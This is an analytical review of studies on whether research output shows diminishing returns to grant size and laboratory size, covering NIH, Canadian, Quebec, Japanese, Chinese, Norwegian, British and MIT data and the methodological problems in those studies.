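The conversion is approximate because overhead varies between universities. In *Indirect costs and scientific impact at NIMH*, Perlis (2025) found a mean overhead rate of 47.9% across 5,143 of the mental health institute's projects, with a standard deviation of 16.2 percentage points. If universities charged overhead on all direct costs, $400,000 in total costs would leave about $304,000 for research at a university with a rate one standard deviation below the mean, and about $244,000 at a university one standard deviation above it. Inflation also affects the comparison, since Berg's figures are in 2006 dollars.

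The gap between Berg's threshold and Basson and colleagues' is the hardest to explain, because they studied the same institute in similar ways. Basson and colleagues measured funding better, using a three-year average, which is some reason to prefer their lower threshold. But Mairesse and colleagues, who studied 240 PIs at one highly selective American university, found no sign that extra money ever reduced the number of papers. According to the trade magazine R&D World, a preprint that NIH cited for its 2026 proposal, probably Lauer's, found that marginal returns fell markedly once a PI had about as much money as three R01s provide. That is compatible with a peak at $400,000, because returns can start to fall well before the fall becomes large.

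### The "sweet spot" and its arithmetic

Wahls's sweet spot of $400,000 is also close to the median funding of NIH investigators. But output per dollar is highest in a laboratory with more funding than that, because the average return is still rising when the marginal return peaks. To estimate how much more, suppose the marginal return is zero for a laboratory with no money, a third of its peak at $200,000, at its peak at $400,000, and a third of its peak again at $800,000, and changes linearly between these points. Adding up the marginal returns up to a laboratory's funding level gives its output. The table scales the results so that a laboratory with $400,000 produces 10 units.

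| Money for each laboratory | Output of each | Output per $100,000 | Output from $800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 2 | 1.0 | 8 |
| $400,000 | 10 | 2.5 | 20 |
| $660,000 | 22 | 3.4 | 27 |
| $800,000 | 26 | 3.3 | 26 |

Read literally, Wahls's figures imply that the most efficient laboratory would have about $660,000, and that one laboratory with $800,000 would produce 30% more than two with $400,000 each. They therefore support making the typical NIH laboratory bigger.

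The figures for small laboratories also conflict with Lorsch's, although Wahls says that the NIGMS and NIH-wide studies reached "essentially identical conclusions". A first R01 takes a PI from nothing to about $300,000 in total costs, and a third takes the PI from about $600,000 to $900,000. On the curve behind the table, the third R01 would add about one and a half times as much output as the first. Lorsch found that it added a fifth as much. Lorsch counted papers and Lauer's group counted citations, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The evidence that returns fall at high levels of funding is stronger than the evidence that small laboratories are inefficient, because only the evidence about small laboratories depends on the rising part of Lauer's curve.

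Wahls proposed that NIH give every funded investigator at least $200,000 and at most $800,000 a year in total costs. In fiscal year 2015, 5,038 investigators received more than the maximum, for a total of $8.39 billion. Cutting each to $800,000 would free $4.36 billion. Another 2,302 investigators received between $10,000 and $200,000, and raising them to the minimum would cost $0.14 billion. The remaining $4.22 billion would fund about 10,500 new investigators at $400,000 each.

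The maximum makes sense even on the S-shaped curve. Above $800,000, a dollar yields at most a third of the peak rate, while in a new laboratory with $400,000 it would yield about 42% of the peak rate on average. This gain is small enough that it would disappear if the marginal return stayed at a third of its peak above $800,000 and new investigators were four-fifths as productive as existing ones. The minimum is harder to defend. The investigators below it had about $139,000 each on average, and on this curve the money needed to raise them to the minimum would produce more in new laboratories with $400,000 each.

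### Comparing institutions

Wahls (2018), in *High cost of bias*, asked whether returns also diminish for whole institutions. He used data from 2006 to 2015 on a cross-section of universities and institutes that received between $3 million and $440 million a year from NIH. Institutions produced fewer papers and citations per dollar the more NIH money they received in total, per award and per investigator. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Is NIH funding seeing diminishing returns?*, applicants from prestigious institutions had 65% higher success rates and received awards 50% larger on average, but less prestigious institutions produced 65% more papers and had 35% more citation impact per dollar.

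These averages imply that a typical award at a prestigious institution was about 50% larger than one elsewhere but produced about 9% fewer papers and had about 11% more citation impact. The two groups probably differ in ways besides award size, so the comparison does not show that extra money produces no additional papers. Prestigious institutions may do more expensive kinds of research, pay higher salaries, or put more work into each paper.

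Comparing output per dollar against dollars also creates a statistical problem, because funding appears in both variables. If a database overstates an institution's funding, the institution will look both richer and less productive than it is, and an understatement does the reverse. These errors produce an inverse correlation even where returns are constant. Plotting output against funding avoids part of the problem. McAllister and Wagner made this kind of comparison for American universities and found a nearly straight line.

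## Many small grants or few large ones: Canada, Quebec and other countries

The Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada (NSERC), the main source of research money for many of the country's university scientists, has traditionally given small grants to most researchers. It funded 62% of them in 2012, while the US National Science Foundation, which gives much larger grants, had a success rate of 23% in 2010. By 2012 NSERC was moving towards bigger grants for high performers. Fortin and Currie asked whether researchers with bigger NSERC grants had produced more science per dollar.

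### Canadian grantees in three fields

Fortin and Currie studied 374 researchers who won NSERC Discovery Grants in 2002: 126 in animal biology, 109 in chemistry, and 139 in ecology and evolution. Discovery Grants pay for running costs such as students, supplies and fieldwork. Fortin and Currie added up each researcher's NSERC money over four years and compared it with four measures of impact, all based on papers published from 2003 to 2006: the number of papers, the citations those papers had received by March 2012, the citations to the researcher's most cited paper, and the number of papers among roughly the top 5% in the discipline. They took logarithms of funding and impact and fitted straight lines, so each slope is an elasticity.

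| Measure | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations to the most cited paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Funding explained little of the difference between researchers, from 3% of the variation in highly cited papers to 28% in chemists' papers. Most of the slopes were below 1, and Fortin and Currie concluded that NSERC would get more from many small grants than from a few big ones.

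The evidence for that is strongest for papers in animal biology and in ecology. With an elasticity of 0.4, two researchers on half the money each would publish about 50% more papers than one researcher with all of it. The evidence for citations is much weaker, because none of the three slopes differs significantly from 1. Their average, with more weight on the more precise ones, is about 0.85, with a 95% range of roughly 0.64 to 1.07. On those figures, the effect of splitting a grant in two could range from a 5% fall in total citations to a 28% rise. The study is therefore good evidence that concentrating money does not increase citations, though it does little to show that concentration greatly reduces them.

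Even the result for papers depends partly on the smallest grants, those below the apparent threshold of about $16,000 to $25,000 a year. When Fortin and Currie excluded researchers below it, the elasticity for papers rose from 0.40 to 0.98 in animal biology and from 0.84 to 1.12 in chemistry. Both new values are consistent with constant returns. Fortin and Currie write that their conclusion survives this change, but that seems doubtful for papers in these two fields. However, they picked the thresholds by eye and had too little data to confirm that the slope changes there.

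### One large grant or two small ones

Smaller grants may also suit a funder that mainly wants outstanding papers. Fortin and Currie estimated that the best paper of a researcher with twice the average funding would get 58% more citations than the best paper of a researcher with average funding. But the same money could support two such average researchers, and the better-funded researcher's best paper would get 14% fewer citations than the better of their two best papers.

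This is because researchers with the same funding differ so much in how often their best papers are cited. Suppose one in ten researchers on ordinary grants has a hit with 1,000 citations and the other nine have a best paper with 10, for an average of 109. If a large grant raises this by 58%, its holder's best paper averages 172 citations. Two researchers on ordinary grants have a 19% chance of at least one hit, so the better of their best papers averages 198. Here, the extra chance of a hit from funding a second researcher is worth more than the gain from giving one researcher more money. If anything, the Canadian comparison is biased towards large grants, because NSERC had given them to people its reviewers rated highly.

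Two small grants also yielded 20% more highly cited papers than one large grant. The slopes in the table suggest an advantage of about 50% to 70%, but the 20% figure is probably more accurate. Some researchers have no highly cited papers, and zero has no logarithm, so an analyst must usually add a constant to every count, which flattens the slope and makes the advantage look larger.

Fortin and Currie also followed the same researchers over time, which the NIH comparisons did not do. The best predictor of a researcher's impact in 2007–2010 was the same researcher's impact in 2003–2006. Grantees whose NSERC funding rose between 2002–2005 and 2006–2009 did not, on average, publish more in the later period. Differences in talent between researchers cannot easily explain this result. But a laboratory may need several years to turn a bigger grant into papers, and the absence of a significant relationship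 in a few hundred people does not rule out a moderate one.

*Human capital, gender, institutional environment and research funding* (2025) reports that German psychologists who won grants published 44% more than their own earlier record would predict. This contrasts with the Canadian finding but is compatible with it, because the German estimate compares having a grant with having none, while all the Canadians already had one. The first grant may matter a good deal, and increasing it may matter rather less.

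Some of the Canadians also held grants from the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, which were typically much larger than their NSERC grants. They had no more impact than colleagues with NSERC money alone, and neither did researchers with extra grants for equipment or from Quebec's provincial council. Fortin and Currie inferred that councils should not let researchers hold grants from more than one council. That inference goes too far, because health-related research may cost more per paper. Fortin and Currie also had no record of money from outside these agencies, and leaving it out would bias the slopes if it varied with NSERC funding.

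### Every university researcher in Quebec

Mongeon and colleagues had much fuller records, from a provincial government database of every grant that Quebec's university researchers received from 1998 to 2012. The funding totalled C$8.1 billion from more than 900 organisations, with about half coming from the three federal and three provincial research councils. The team split each grant equally among its applicants, left out contracts and equipment grants, and compared each researcher's annual funding with papers published from 2000 to 2013. The sample had 4,742 researchers in health, 3,142 in natural sciences and engineering, and 4,836 in social sciences.

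They estimated elasticities for the whole sample and again without statistical outliers, people whose results strongly affected the fitted line. The table shows how much excluding them changed the estimates. "Top-cited papers" are the 10% most cited in their speciality.

| Field | Papers, everyone | Papers, no outliers | Top-cited papers, everyone | Top-cited papers, no outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
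| Health | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 1.22 |
| Social sciences | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

In natural sciences and engineering, leaving out 60 of the 3,142 researchers nearly triples the elasticity for papers. For top-cited papers, the same omission changes the policy advice from spreading the money to concentrating it.

The low figures for the whole sample are also hard to interpret. About a fifth of the researchers had no grant, and since zero has no logarithm, Mongeon and colleagues must have entered some token amount for them. If the token was $1, the step from no grant to $50,000 equals more than 15 doublings on a logarithmic scale. If researchers with $50,000 published three times as much as those with nothing, the elasticity between the two groups would then be only 0.1, regardless of the returns between $50,000 and $100,000.

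A third measure, the average number of citations per paper relative to the field, had elasticities of 0.20 to 0.30 in the whole sample. Because this measure is an average, an elasticity below one does not show diminishing returns, although Mongeon and colleagues interpret it that way. A laboratory that doubled its funding and published twice as many equally well-cited papers would have constant returns, but its average would not change. Any positive elasticity would mean that better-funded researchers' papers were cited more on average, as well as being more numerous.

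The local regression curves are more informative. Most of them rise steeply at first and bend at about C$50,000 a year. After that the three fields differ:

- In health, output and impact keep rising, more slowly, as far as the data go.
- In social sciences the curves are more or less flat, and for top-cited papers there is a steady decline.
- In natural sciences and engineering, the curves rise until about C$300,000 a year and then fall.

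These curves exclude the outliers, among them the 20 best-funded researchers in each field. In natural sciences and engineering, those 20 had 22% of all the money. They received about 40 times as much as other researchers and published 5 times as many papers, which were cited slightly less than average. In health, the top 20 had 27 times the money and published 6 times as many papers. In social sciences, the two ratios were much closer, with 32 times the money and 19 times as many papers.

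Mongeon and colleagues looked up these people's academic profiles and found that most were older researchers with important administrative jobs. Many in natural sciences and engineering were deans or heads of department. Mongeon's team suggests that senior figures may lend their reputation to an application while their co-applicants do most of the work. Splitting a grant equally between applicants would then credit a dean with money that someone else had spent productively. This could also explain part of the decline above C$300,000, so the decline is weak evidence that a working laboratory gets less done when it has more money.

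Both Canadian teams recommended smaller grants for more people, but NSERC seems to have done the opposite. In *Patterns of Research Funding Across Research Subjects*, Parhizkari and Ghiasi (2026) examined its awards from 2001 to 2024 and found that total funding rose while the number of funded projects declined, especially after 2017. They think fewer researchers may be sharing the money. But they counted awards rather than researchers, so the decline could also mean that each researcher held fewer awards.

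### Japan, China and Norway

Japan's largest source of grants for basic research, the Grants-in-Aid programme, makes awards ranging from under 1 million yen to over 1 billion. Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, studied 182,810 of these grants in life science and medicine that began between 1991 and 2013. They measured new ideas rather than citations, using the standard subject terms with which the US National Library of Medicine labels biomedical papers. A term counted as an "emerging keyword" in a given year if it was among the 5% whose use was growing fastest. A "highly successful" one also had to appear at least ten times as often a decade later, and more than 100 times. Several of the terms that passed, such as "apoptosis" in 1991, were connected with work that later won Nobel Prizes.

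PIs with larger grants produced more papers and more emerging keywords in the six years after the grant began, but doubling the money did not double either. The number of highly successful keywords rose with grant size up to 50 million yen (about $450,000 at 110 yen to the dollar) and was lower above that. Grants of less than 5 million yen (about $45,000) had the best results per yen. The abstract gives the 5 million yen as an annual amount, but the analysis uses the total for the whole project, often three years. Ohniwa and colleagues conclude that a funder should spread its money, although an individual PI does better with a large grant.

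Ohniwa and colleagues' method makes small grants look efficient because they counted every paper they could match to the PI, whether or not the grant had paid for it. A PI who publishes ten papers in six years regardless of funding would have five papers per million yen with a grant of 2 million yen, but only half a paper per million yen with a grant of 20 million. Small grants would therefore look more efficient even if the money had no effect. The researchers had data on each PI's output in the three years before the grant, so they could have calculated the increase in output per yen, but they used total output instead.

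They also counted only the PI's own papers, reasoning that including other researchers' papers could bias the assessment, especially for larger grants, which tend to involve more people. But comparing only the PI's papers with the cost of the whole grant makes large grants look less productive than they are. The problem is most serious for the centre of excellence grants, which exceeded 1 billion yen and aimed to build up research bases at universities. A more useful result is that winners of Specially Promoted Research grants, another of the programme's categories, produced the most highly successful keywords before their grants began. These researchers had apparently won their grants for good ideas they had already published.

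In China, the average grant in the National Natural Science Foundation's largest programme quadrupled from 180,000 yuan in 2001 to 720,000 in 2020. In *How large of a grant size is appropriate?*, Duan (2022) looked for the most productive grant size in physics (308 projects), geography (275) and management (156), using projects from 2011. Duan compared each project with the best performers that had similar amounts of money and people, then estimated whether slightly more of either would raise output proportionally, raise it less than proportionally, or reduce it.

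The answer varied by discipline. Physics projects averaged 658,000 yuan and would have done best with about 600,000 and smaller teams. Geography grants were about the right size for producing papers and a little small for producing citations. Management projects needed more people rather than more money. Disciplines may plausibly differ in this way, but the exact figures deserve little weight. Grant sizes varied little within each discipline, ranging from 450,000 to 760,000 yuan in physics, which makes the best size hard to estimate. The 380,000 yuan recommended for management appears to rest on two projects. Duan also excluded every project that had produced nothing.

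*Sammenheng mellom prosjektegenskaper og resultater for Forskningsrådets tildelinger* (Svege, Atta-Owusu and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by Norway's research council, compares the characteristics and results of 12,723 projects that the council funded between 2010 and 2024. Larger grants were associated with more papers, more completed doctorates and a higher citation index, but not with a higher share of papers among the 10% most cited.

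If a project publishes twice as many papers and the same share of them are highly cited, it has twice as many highly cited papers, so large grants can produce more top papers even when the share is constant. A positive correlation does not show whether results grew as fast as funding, which a council would need to know before changing the size of its grants. Svege and colleagues warn that many of the results are simple counts that the projects self-reported, and that the analysis cannot explain why the results vary with grant size.

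### Counting studies for and against

Aagaard and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of funding and performance, 19 of which looked at grant size. Seventeen of these found a negative relationship, no clear relationship, or returns that stagnated or diminished above some threshold. The other two found a positive relationship but did not check whether returns diminished at higher levels.

The 17-to-2 split is less decisive than it sounds, because the two sides do not contradict each other. A study on the positive side might have been counted with the majority if its analysts had tested whether returns diminished as funding rose. The 17 also differ in what they found. One, the comparison of NIH's ordinary and stimulus grants, suggested constant returns. Another covered 227 projects reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences and found no significant difference in citation impact among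 nine levels of funding, which is a far stronger claim than diminishing returns. Ten of the 24 studies correlated money with output without adjusting for other differences between researchers.

The review includes a study by Fedderke and Goldschmidt of 76 holders of generously funded research chairs in South Africa. The chairs were associated with moderate gains in papers and citations. But each additional paper from high-performing chairholders cost 22 times as much as one from similar researchers without a chair, and each additional citation cost 32 times as much. Results were more favourable for centres of excellence, which concentrate money in large groups. Ida and Fukuzawa found that such centres in Japan had higher output in four of eight fields. In a study of 12 Scandinavian centres, groups already at the top gained less than groups with less recognition.

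Aagaard and colleagues thought that most countries had gone too far towards concentration, though they also considered very small grants inefficient. An article about the review in Research Professional News called the results "not clear-cut". Few of the works in the review argued for concentration. Hicks and Katz did, on the grounds that researchers' output is distributed more unequally than their funding. Shibayama's analysis of Japanese university researchers found that funding was distributed more unequally than output.

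*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) gives other arguments for concentration. A few scientists produce a large share of the output, past performance predicts future performance, and giving everyone similar sums might discourage the best. Telescopes, particle accelerators and large databases also need more money than a small grant provides. These are good reasons to pay for shared facilities and to give better researchers more, but how much more depends on how quickly returns diminish for those researchers too.

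### From small grants to large ones

The Canadian results apply best to grants of the size studied. Fortin and Currie saw no plateau, but they note that all their NSERC grants were far below the $700,000 a year at which NIGMS grantees seemed to reach one. Their data can suggest whether a chemist should have $30,000 or $60,000, but not whether an American laboratory with $1 million would accomplish less if it lost a third of its funding. Extending the fitted line that far assumes that the elasticity stays the same at funding levels nobody in the sample had.

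A Canadian grant also covers fewer kinds of expenses than an NIH grant. The sample R01 budget described earlier totals $627,500, but that includes overhead, part of the PI's salary and equipment. Excluding those leaves $325,000 for staff, students, supplies and other running costs that a Discovery Grant might cover. Comparing Canadian thresholds with total NIH costs would therefore make American laboratories look about twice as far above the thresholds as they are.

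Quebec's health researchers are the nearest Canadian equivalent to NIH grantees, and their output kept rising with funding. This is more consistent with the NIH studies that found diminishing returns than with those that found a plateau. But funders in the two countries choose from different pools. NIH turns away most applications, so the best applicants it rejects are probably closer in ability to those it funds than they would be at an agency that supports most researchers. Spreading money more widely could therefore work better in the United States than in Canada, even if returns diminish equally fast in both.

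In a direct comparison cited by Fortin and Currie, Campbell and colleagues found that researchers funded by the US National Cancer Institute were no more productive than those funded by its Canadian counterpart, although the Americans received much more money. Some of the extra money presumably paid for salaries and overhead that the Canadian grants did not have to cover.

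## Laboratory size: what each extra researcher adds

Most of a laboratory's money pays for people, so analysts can also look for diminishing returns with headcounts instead of funding. Headcounts avoid some problems with grant records, such as varying overhead rates and grants from agencies outside the data. They also let analysts estimate separately how much a postdoc and a doctoral student add.

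### A straight line in British biology

In October 2012 and October 2013, Isabelle Cook and Sam Grange of the University of Sussex emailed 2,849 PIs in British biology departments to ask how many people worked in their groups. With Adam Eyre-Walker, they analysed the 398 (14%) who replied and had spent the previous five years at the same university, and reported the results in *Research groups*. The average group had 7.3 people, typically the PI, three doctoral students, two postdocs and one or two others. Groups had published an average of 22 papers in five years, but the number ranged from 0 to 177, and group size explained less than 20% of the variation.

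On logarithmic scales the slope was 0.57, so a group twice as large published about 48% more papers. That looks like clear evidence of diminishing returns. But when Cook and colleagues worked with the raw numbers, neither of the two curves they tried fitted significantly better than a straight line:

papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × members other than the PI

On this line, a PI with no group publishes about ten papers in five years, and each member adds about two more, whatever the group's size. Cook and colleagues concluded that output per head fell because the PI's larger contribution was averaged over more people, not because large groups became less efficient.

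The line is consistent with the slope of 0.57. At the average group size, 10% more people means an extra 0.73 of a person, which adds 1.4 papers to the group's 22. Output therefore rises by about 6%, an elasticity of 0.63.

### Output per head and the next member

In the British figures, a PI contributes about as much output as five other lab members. The table counts the PI as 5 units of output and each other member as 1.

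| Members besides the PI | Output of the group | Output per head | Gain from one more member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 15 | 20 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 30 | 35 | 1.13 | 1 |

Output per head gets closer and closer to 1 but never drops below it, and the sixteenth member adds as much as the sixth.

Moving people between these groups would leave total output unchanged. Suppose a funder instead splits the group of fifteen in two and promotes one of its postdocs to lead one half. If the postdoc becomes as productive as the original PI, output rises from 20 to 24. If the postdoc still produces 1 unit, output stays at 20. Splitting a group therefore helps only if another capable PI is available.

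A new PI also costs more than a new member. Since a new PI adds 10.1 papers and a new member adds 1.9, the two are equally good value if a PI costs about 5.3 times as much as a member. Cook and colleagues thought it unlikely that a British PI cost more than five times as much as the average postdoc or student, so they recommended hiring more PIs. They conceded that this would probably lower the average quality of PIs. In the preprint of *Research groups*, they also noted that if the number of PIs is fixed, there is no reason to restrict the size of their groups.

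### How much of the output belongs to the PI?

David Currie, co-author of the Canadian study of small and large grants, reviewed the paper and objected to the claim that PIs are five times as productive as other members (PeerJ, *Review History*, 2015). The survey included PIs who worked without students or postdocs, but no students or postdocs who worked without a PI. If PIs do less of their own research as their groups grow, each member must be producing more than 1.9 papers. A funder deciding whether to pay for another member can still use the 1.9 figure because it is the net gain, but it can't be used to work out who did the research.

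Papers by PIs without groups had an average of 12.3 authors, so many of these PIs' ten papers must have come from collaborations, some probably with other PIs' groups. A paper by two PIs counts once for each of them, so doubling the number of PIs might add fewer distinct papers than the line suggests.

The survey also compared a group's size on one day with its papers from the previous five years. A PI whose group had recently shrunk would appear to have published a lot with few people, and one whose group had just grown would appear to have published little with many. These mismatches flatten the line and raise its starting point, which exaggerates the PI's share. But productive PIs attract more people, which makes the line steeper.

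The PI's share may also depend on the field. The preprint cites studies of French, German and Mexican groups in which larger groups produced less per head. In two other studies, one of American biomedical institutions and one of Norwegian microbiologists, output was proportional to group size. Cook and colleagues suggest that a PI in a field that depends on laboratory work gets little done without a group. If so, a new PI in such a field would add little more output than a new postdoc.

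Crediting the PI with the whole group's output also affects comparisons between universities. *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (2022) attributes the higher output of professors at prestigious universities to the students, postdocs and other junior researchers who publish with them. A professor with a larger group can publish more papers even if no one in the group is more productive.

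### A citation peak that disappeared

In the preprint, papers from groups of 10 to 15 people had the most citations on average, but the peak was shallow. Grant's *Lab Size Study Stirs Debate* presented a group of this size as the "ideal lab" for producing well-cited studies. Currie pointed out that a similar peak in journal impact factor depended on a handful of very large groups, and advised the researchers to transform their skewed data.

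They did so, and the published version reports no peak. Citations per paper rose with group size, but only by about 9% for each doubling. Total citations therefore probably grew a little faster with group size than the number of papers did, with an elasticity of roughly 0.7.

### Postdocs, students and technicians at MIT

The British survey also found that each postdoc added 3.5 papers over five years and each doctoral student 1.5, while technicians had no detectable effect. Conti and Liu (2015), in *Bringing the lab back in*, studied the differences between types of member in more detail, using complete personnel lists from the biology department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for 1966 to 2000. The lists covered 119 PIs and 5,694 other people. The average laboratory had about 14 members, roughly twice as many as the British groups, and postdocs became more common over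 the period.

Conti and Liu measured how many papers each laboratory published per year and its chance of publishing in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, which they treated as a sign of a breakthrough. *Who to Hire?*, Howie's article for the laboratory supplier Fisher Scientific, reports their estimate that an additional member was associated with an extra quarter of a paper a year, though the increase depended on the type of member.

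| Extra member | Extra papers per year | More likely to publish in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*? |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoc with a fellowship | 0.29 | Yes |
| Postdoc without a fellowship | 0.19 | No detectable effect |
| Graduate student | 0.14 | Yes |
| Technician | No detectable effect | Yes |

Postdocs with fellowships have won outside funding, usually in a competition, and cost the PI's grants little or nothing. They were probably stronger candidates to begin with, and they could choose among good laboratories, so moving ordinary postdocs onto fellowships probably would not raise their output by half.

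For breakthrough papers, graduate students mattered as much as postdocs with fellowships. According to Howie, Liu speculates that students are better placed to work on long, risky projects. The result for technicians suggests that counting all papers can undervalue some staff. But laboratories already doing ambitious work may have hired more technicians.

Howie reports that, in a regression that grouped all postdocs together, a postdoc added 0.31 papers a year, 2.2 times as many as a graduate student. The British ratio was 2.3. At NIH's benchmark stipends, a new postdoc costs about 2.2 times as much as a doctoral student, so the two yield about the same number of papers per dollar of stipend. If tuition, which grants often cover, were included, postdocs would yield more papers per dollar.

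Unlike the British researchers, Conti and Liu found that the gain from each new member shrank as laboratories grew. Beyond 25 people, or 22 for papers in the three top journals, additional members were associated with lower output. The turning points are less certain than the slowdown because they depend on the shape of the fitted curve and on the few very large laboratories. In the British study, the citation peak disappeared when the researchers changed their method.

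### What happens to trainees

Laboratories also train scientists. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups*, found that trainees from large groups were less likely to stay in academia, but those who stayed did better than their counterparts from small groups. They used a crowd-sourced family tree of mentors and trainees in chemistry, physics and neuroscience, linked to publication records.

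An earlier version, *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022), describes the method. A trainee's group was everyone their mentor trained within five years of the trainee's graduation. Groups in the largest quarter for that graduation year counted as big, and those in the smallest quarter as small. Trainees "survived" if they supervised at least one trainee of their own within 25 years, so the study could include only people who had graduated by 1995.

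Among physicists in 1990, 61% of trainees from small groups stayed in academia, compared with 33% from large groups, according to Physics World's *Early career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave*. Among those who stayed, trainees from large groups went on to supervise more people and receive more citations per year. But when Xing and colleagues also counted those who had left, trainees from small groups had more citations on average, and in physics and neuroscience they also supervised more people.

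The survivors' advantage could arise even if large groups gave no better training. If two sets of 100 trainees have the same distribution of ability, and the best 33 stay in one and the best 61 in the other, the average survivor ranks 17th in the first set and 31st in the second. The first set's survivors look more impressive because more of the weaker trainees have left. Xing and colleagues compared trainees with similar early publication records, which should remove some of this effect but probably not all of it.

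The difference in survival may also be exaggerated, because scientists who have trainees of their own are more likely to appear in a crowd-sourced family tree. If contributors recorded only a mentor's successful trainees, the group would appear smaller, and its survival rate higher, than it really was. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that some relationships are missing, and they adjusted for mentors' papers and citations to reduce the bias.

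One proposed explanation is that trainees in large groups leave more often because they compete for the mentor's time. In large groups, trainees who stayed had written more papers with their mentor than those who left, while in small groups there was no noticeable difference. This fits the explanation, but it would also fit mentors choosing to work with the trainees who already looked most promising.

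A large group can have a lower survival rate than a small one and still produce more future PIs. For example, a group of five trainees with a 61% survival rate would produce about three PIs, while a group of fifteen with a 33% rate would produce about five. The ten extra trainees would add about two PIs. Whether that is a poor return depends partly on what the other eight do, since Xing and colleagues counted people as dropouts if they moved to industry or kept publishing without trainees of their own.

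Trainees' prospects also worsened for reasons unrelated to laboratory size. In *The (Changing) Knowledge Production Function*, Conti and Liu (2014) found that later generations of MIT biology trainees took longer to publish a first paper as lead author and published fewer such papers. They point to the growing amount young scientists must learn and the shortage of permanent jobs.

### Do headcount and funding studies agree?

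In studies of both headcount and funding, output usually rises less than proportionally and varies enormously among laboratories of the same size. The British elasticity of 0.57 is within the range of 0.39 to 0.84 that Fortin and Currie found for papers and funding in Canada.

The British results also suggest one reason funding studies find low elasticities, which is that some of them count papers the PI would have published without the grant. If a university pays the PI and grants pay for everyone else at the same rate per person, 10% more grant money adds about 5% more papers to the average group on the British line, an elasticity of about 0.54, even though every extra person adds the same number of papers.

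The evidence conflicts more for large laboratories. Lorsch's figures for NIGMS show a third grant adding only a fifth as many papers as a first, whereas under a linear relationship a third would add as many as a second. The MIT results also point to a slowdown. The British survey cannot settle this, because few of its groups were close to the likely size of a laboratory with three R01s.

The MIT turning point comes at higher spending than most of the NIH thresholds. In a laboratory of 25 with the department's usual mix of staff, stipends for postdocs and students alone would cost over $700,000 a year at NIH's benchmark rates, whereas Basson and colleagues found that NIGMS grantees' output began to taper off at $300,000 in direct costs. But more than half of MIT's postdocs had fellowships, so a PI there could run a large laboratory on fairly modest grants. In a study of grant money, that laboratory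 would look small and unusually efficient, and a cap on the PI's own grants might not affect it.

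## Whether the money causes the output: selection and causal studies

The elasticities in the NIH and Canadian studies describe how output differs among scientists with different amounts of funding. A funder needs to know how one laboratory's output would change if its funding changed. The two can differ a good deal because funders do not hand out money at random. Some of the resulting errors overstate the effect of funding, and others understate it.

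### How comparing grantees misleads

Funders try to pick productive scientists, and this selection makes money appear to raise output more than it does. Suppose b = 0.5 for everyone. On $200,000 each, one scientist would publish 10 papers and an abler colleague 20. The funder recognises the difference and gives the abler one $800,000, which yields 40 papers, while the other gets $200,000. An analyst who sees only grants and papers finds that four times the money went with four times the output, and estimates an elasticity of 1.

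In general, the analyst estimates b + c, where b is the true elasticity and c is the percentage by which underlying productivity is higher among scientists with 1% more funding. In the example, a scientist with four times the funding has twice the underlying productivity, so c is 0.5. Because selection pushes the estimate up, a measured elasticity of 0.4 would imply a true one below 0.4 if nothing else were wrong.

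Mairesse and colleagues, in *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science*, criticise the NIH analyses mainly for ignoring differences in ability. They are right, but correcting that error alone would show returns diminishing faster than NIH thought. It also would not justify the existing division of money. If b is the same for everyone, laboratories that produce less per dollar than the rest have too much funding, however able their PIs are.

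Papers also attract grants, which is reverse causation. Sattari, Bae and colleagues (2022), in *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, examined 10,202 NIH-funded laboratories. In a simple comparison between laboratories, a year's papers were strongly related to funding in the following years and only weakly related to earlier funding. An analyst who compares papers and funding over the same few years will credit some papers to grants that those papers helped to win, which also exaggerates the elasticity.

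Differences in cost between fields push the estimated elasticity down. Suppose returns are constant in two fields, but animal research costs four times as much per paper as computational research. Computational laboratories with $100,000 and $200,000 publish 5 and 10 papers, and animal laboratories with $400,000 and $800,000 also publish 5 and 10. The elasticity is 1 within each field, but fitting all four laboratories together gives 0.2. Fitting each field separately, as Fortin and Currie did, removes much of this error, though costs also vary within fields.

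Unrecorded funding usually flattens the estimated slope as well. Suppose two laboratories publish one paper for every $50,000 they receive, and each has $200,000 in charity funding that is missing from the data. If their recorded grants are $100,000 and $200,000, their total funding is $300,000 and $400,000, and they publish 6 and 8 papers. Recorded funding doubles while output rises by a third, so the estimated elasticity is 0.42 instead of 1. The estimated slope is too steep only if unrecorded money rises more than proportionally with recorded money, as it might if private donors strongly favour scientists with large federal grants.

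Random mistakes in the funding data have a similar effect. If the mistakes are unrelated to true funding, then:

estimated b = true b × (spread of true funding) / (spread of true funding + spread of errors)

Here "spread" means the variance of the logarithm.

Matching papers to the wrong year's funding acts like random error, so it also pulls the estimate towards zero. Sattari and colleagues found that more than half of the extra papers from a funding increase appeared in the third year after it. Even with payroll records, Mairesse and colleagues could trace only 21% of papers to a single grant in a single year. More than half of the papers drew on several grants over several years.

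### Following the same laboratories over time

One remedy is to compare each PI with the same PI in other years. Economists do this with "fixed effects", which remove the influence of anything about a PI that stays constant, including talent and the usual cost of research in the field. Sattari and colleagues applied the method to payroll and purchasing records from 72 American campuses. An extra $100,000 from NIH in one year led to about 0.8 more papers over the next three years. Future funding barely predicted current papers, which suggests that the method removed most of the reverse causation.

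Sattari and colleagues counted every paper by anyone who had ever worked on the PI's grants, including papers that former trainees wrote elsewhere. This gave a gain of 0.8 papers per $100,000, or about $125,000 per extra paper. When they counted only papers that acknowledged the grants, the gain fell to 0.12, or about $830,000 per extra paper. This narrower count misses much of the trainees' later work, but the broader one includes the same paper for every laboratory that ever paid one of its authors, so a funder cannot add up the gains across laboratories.

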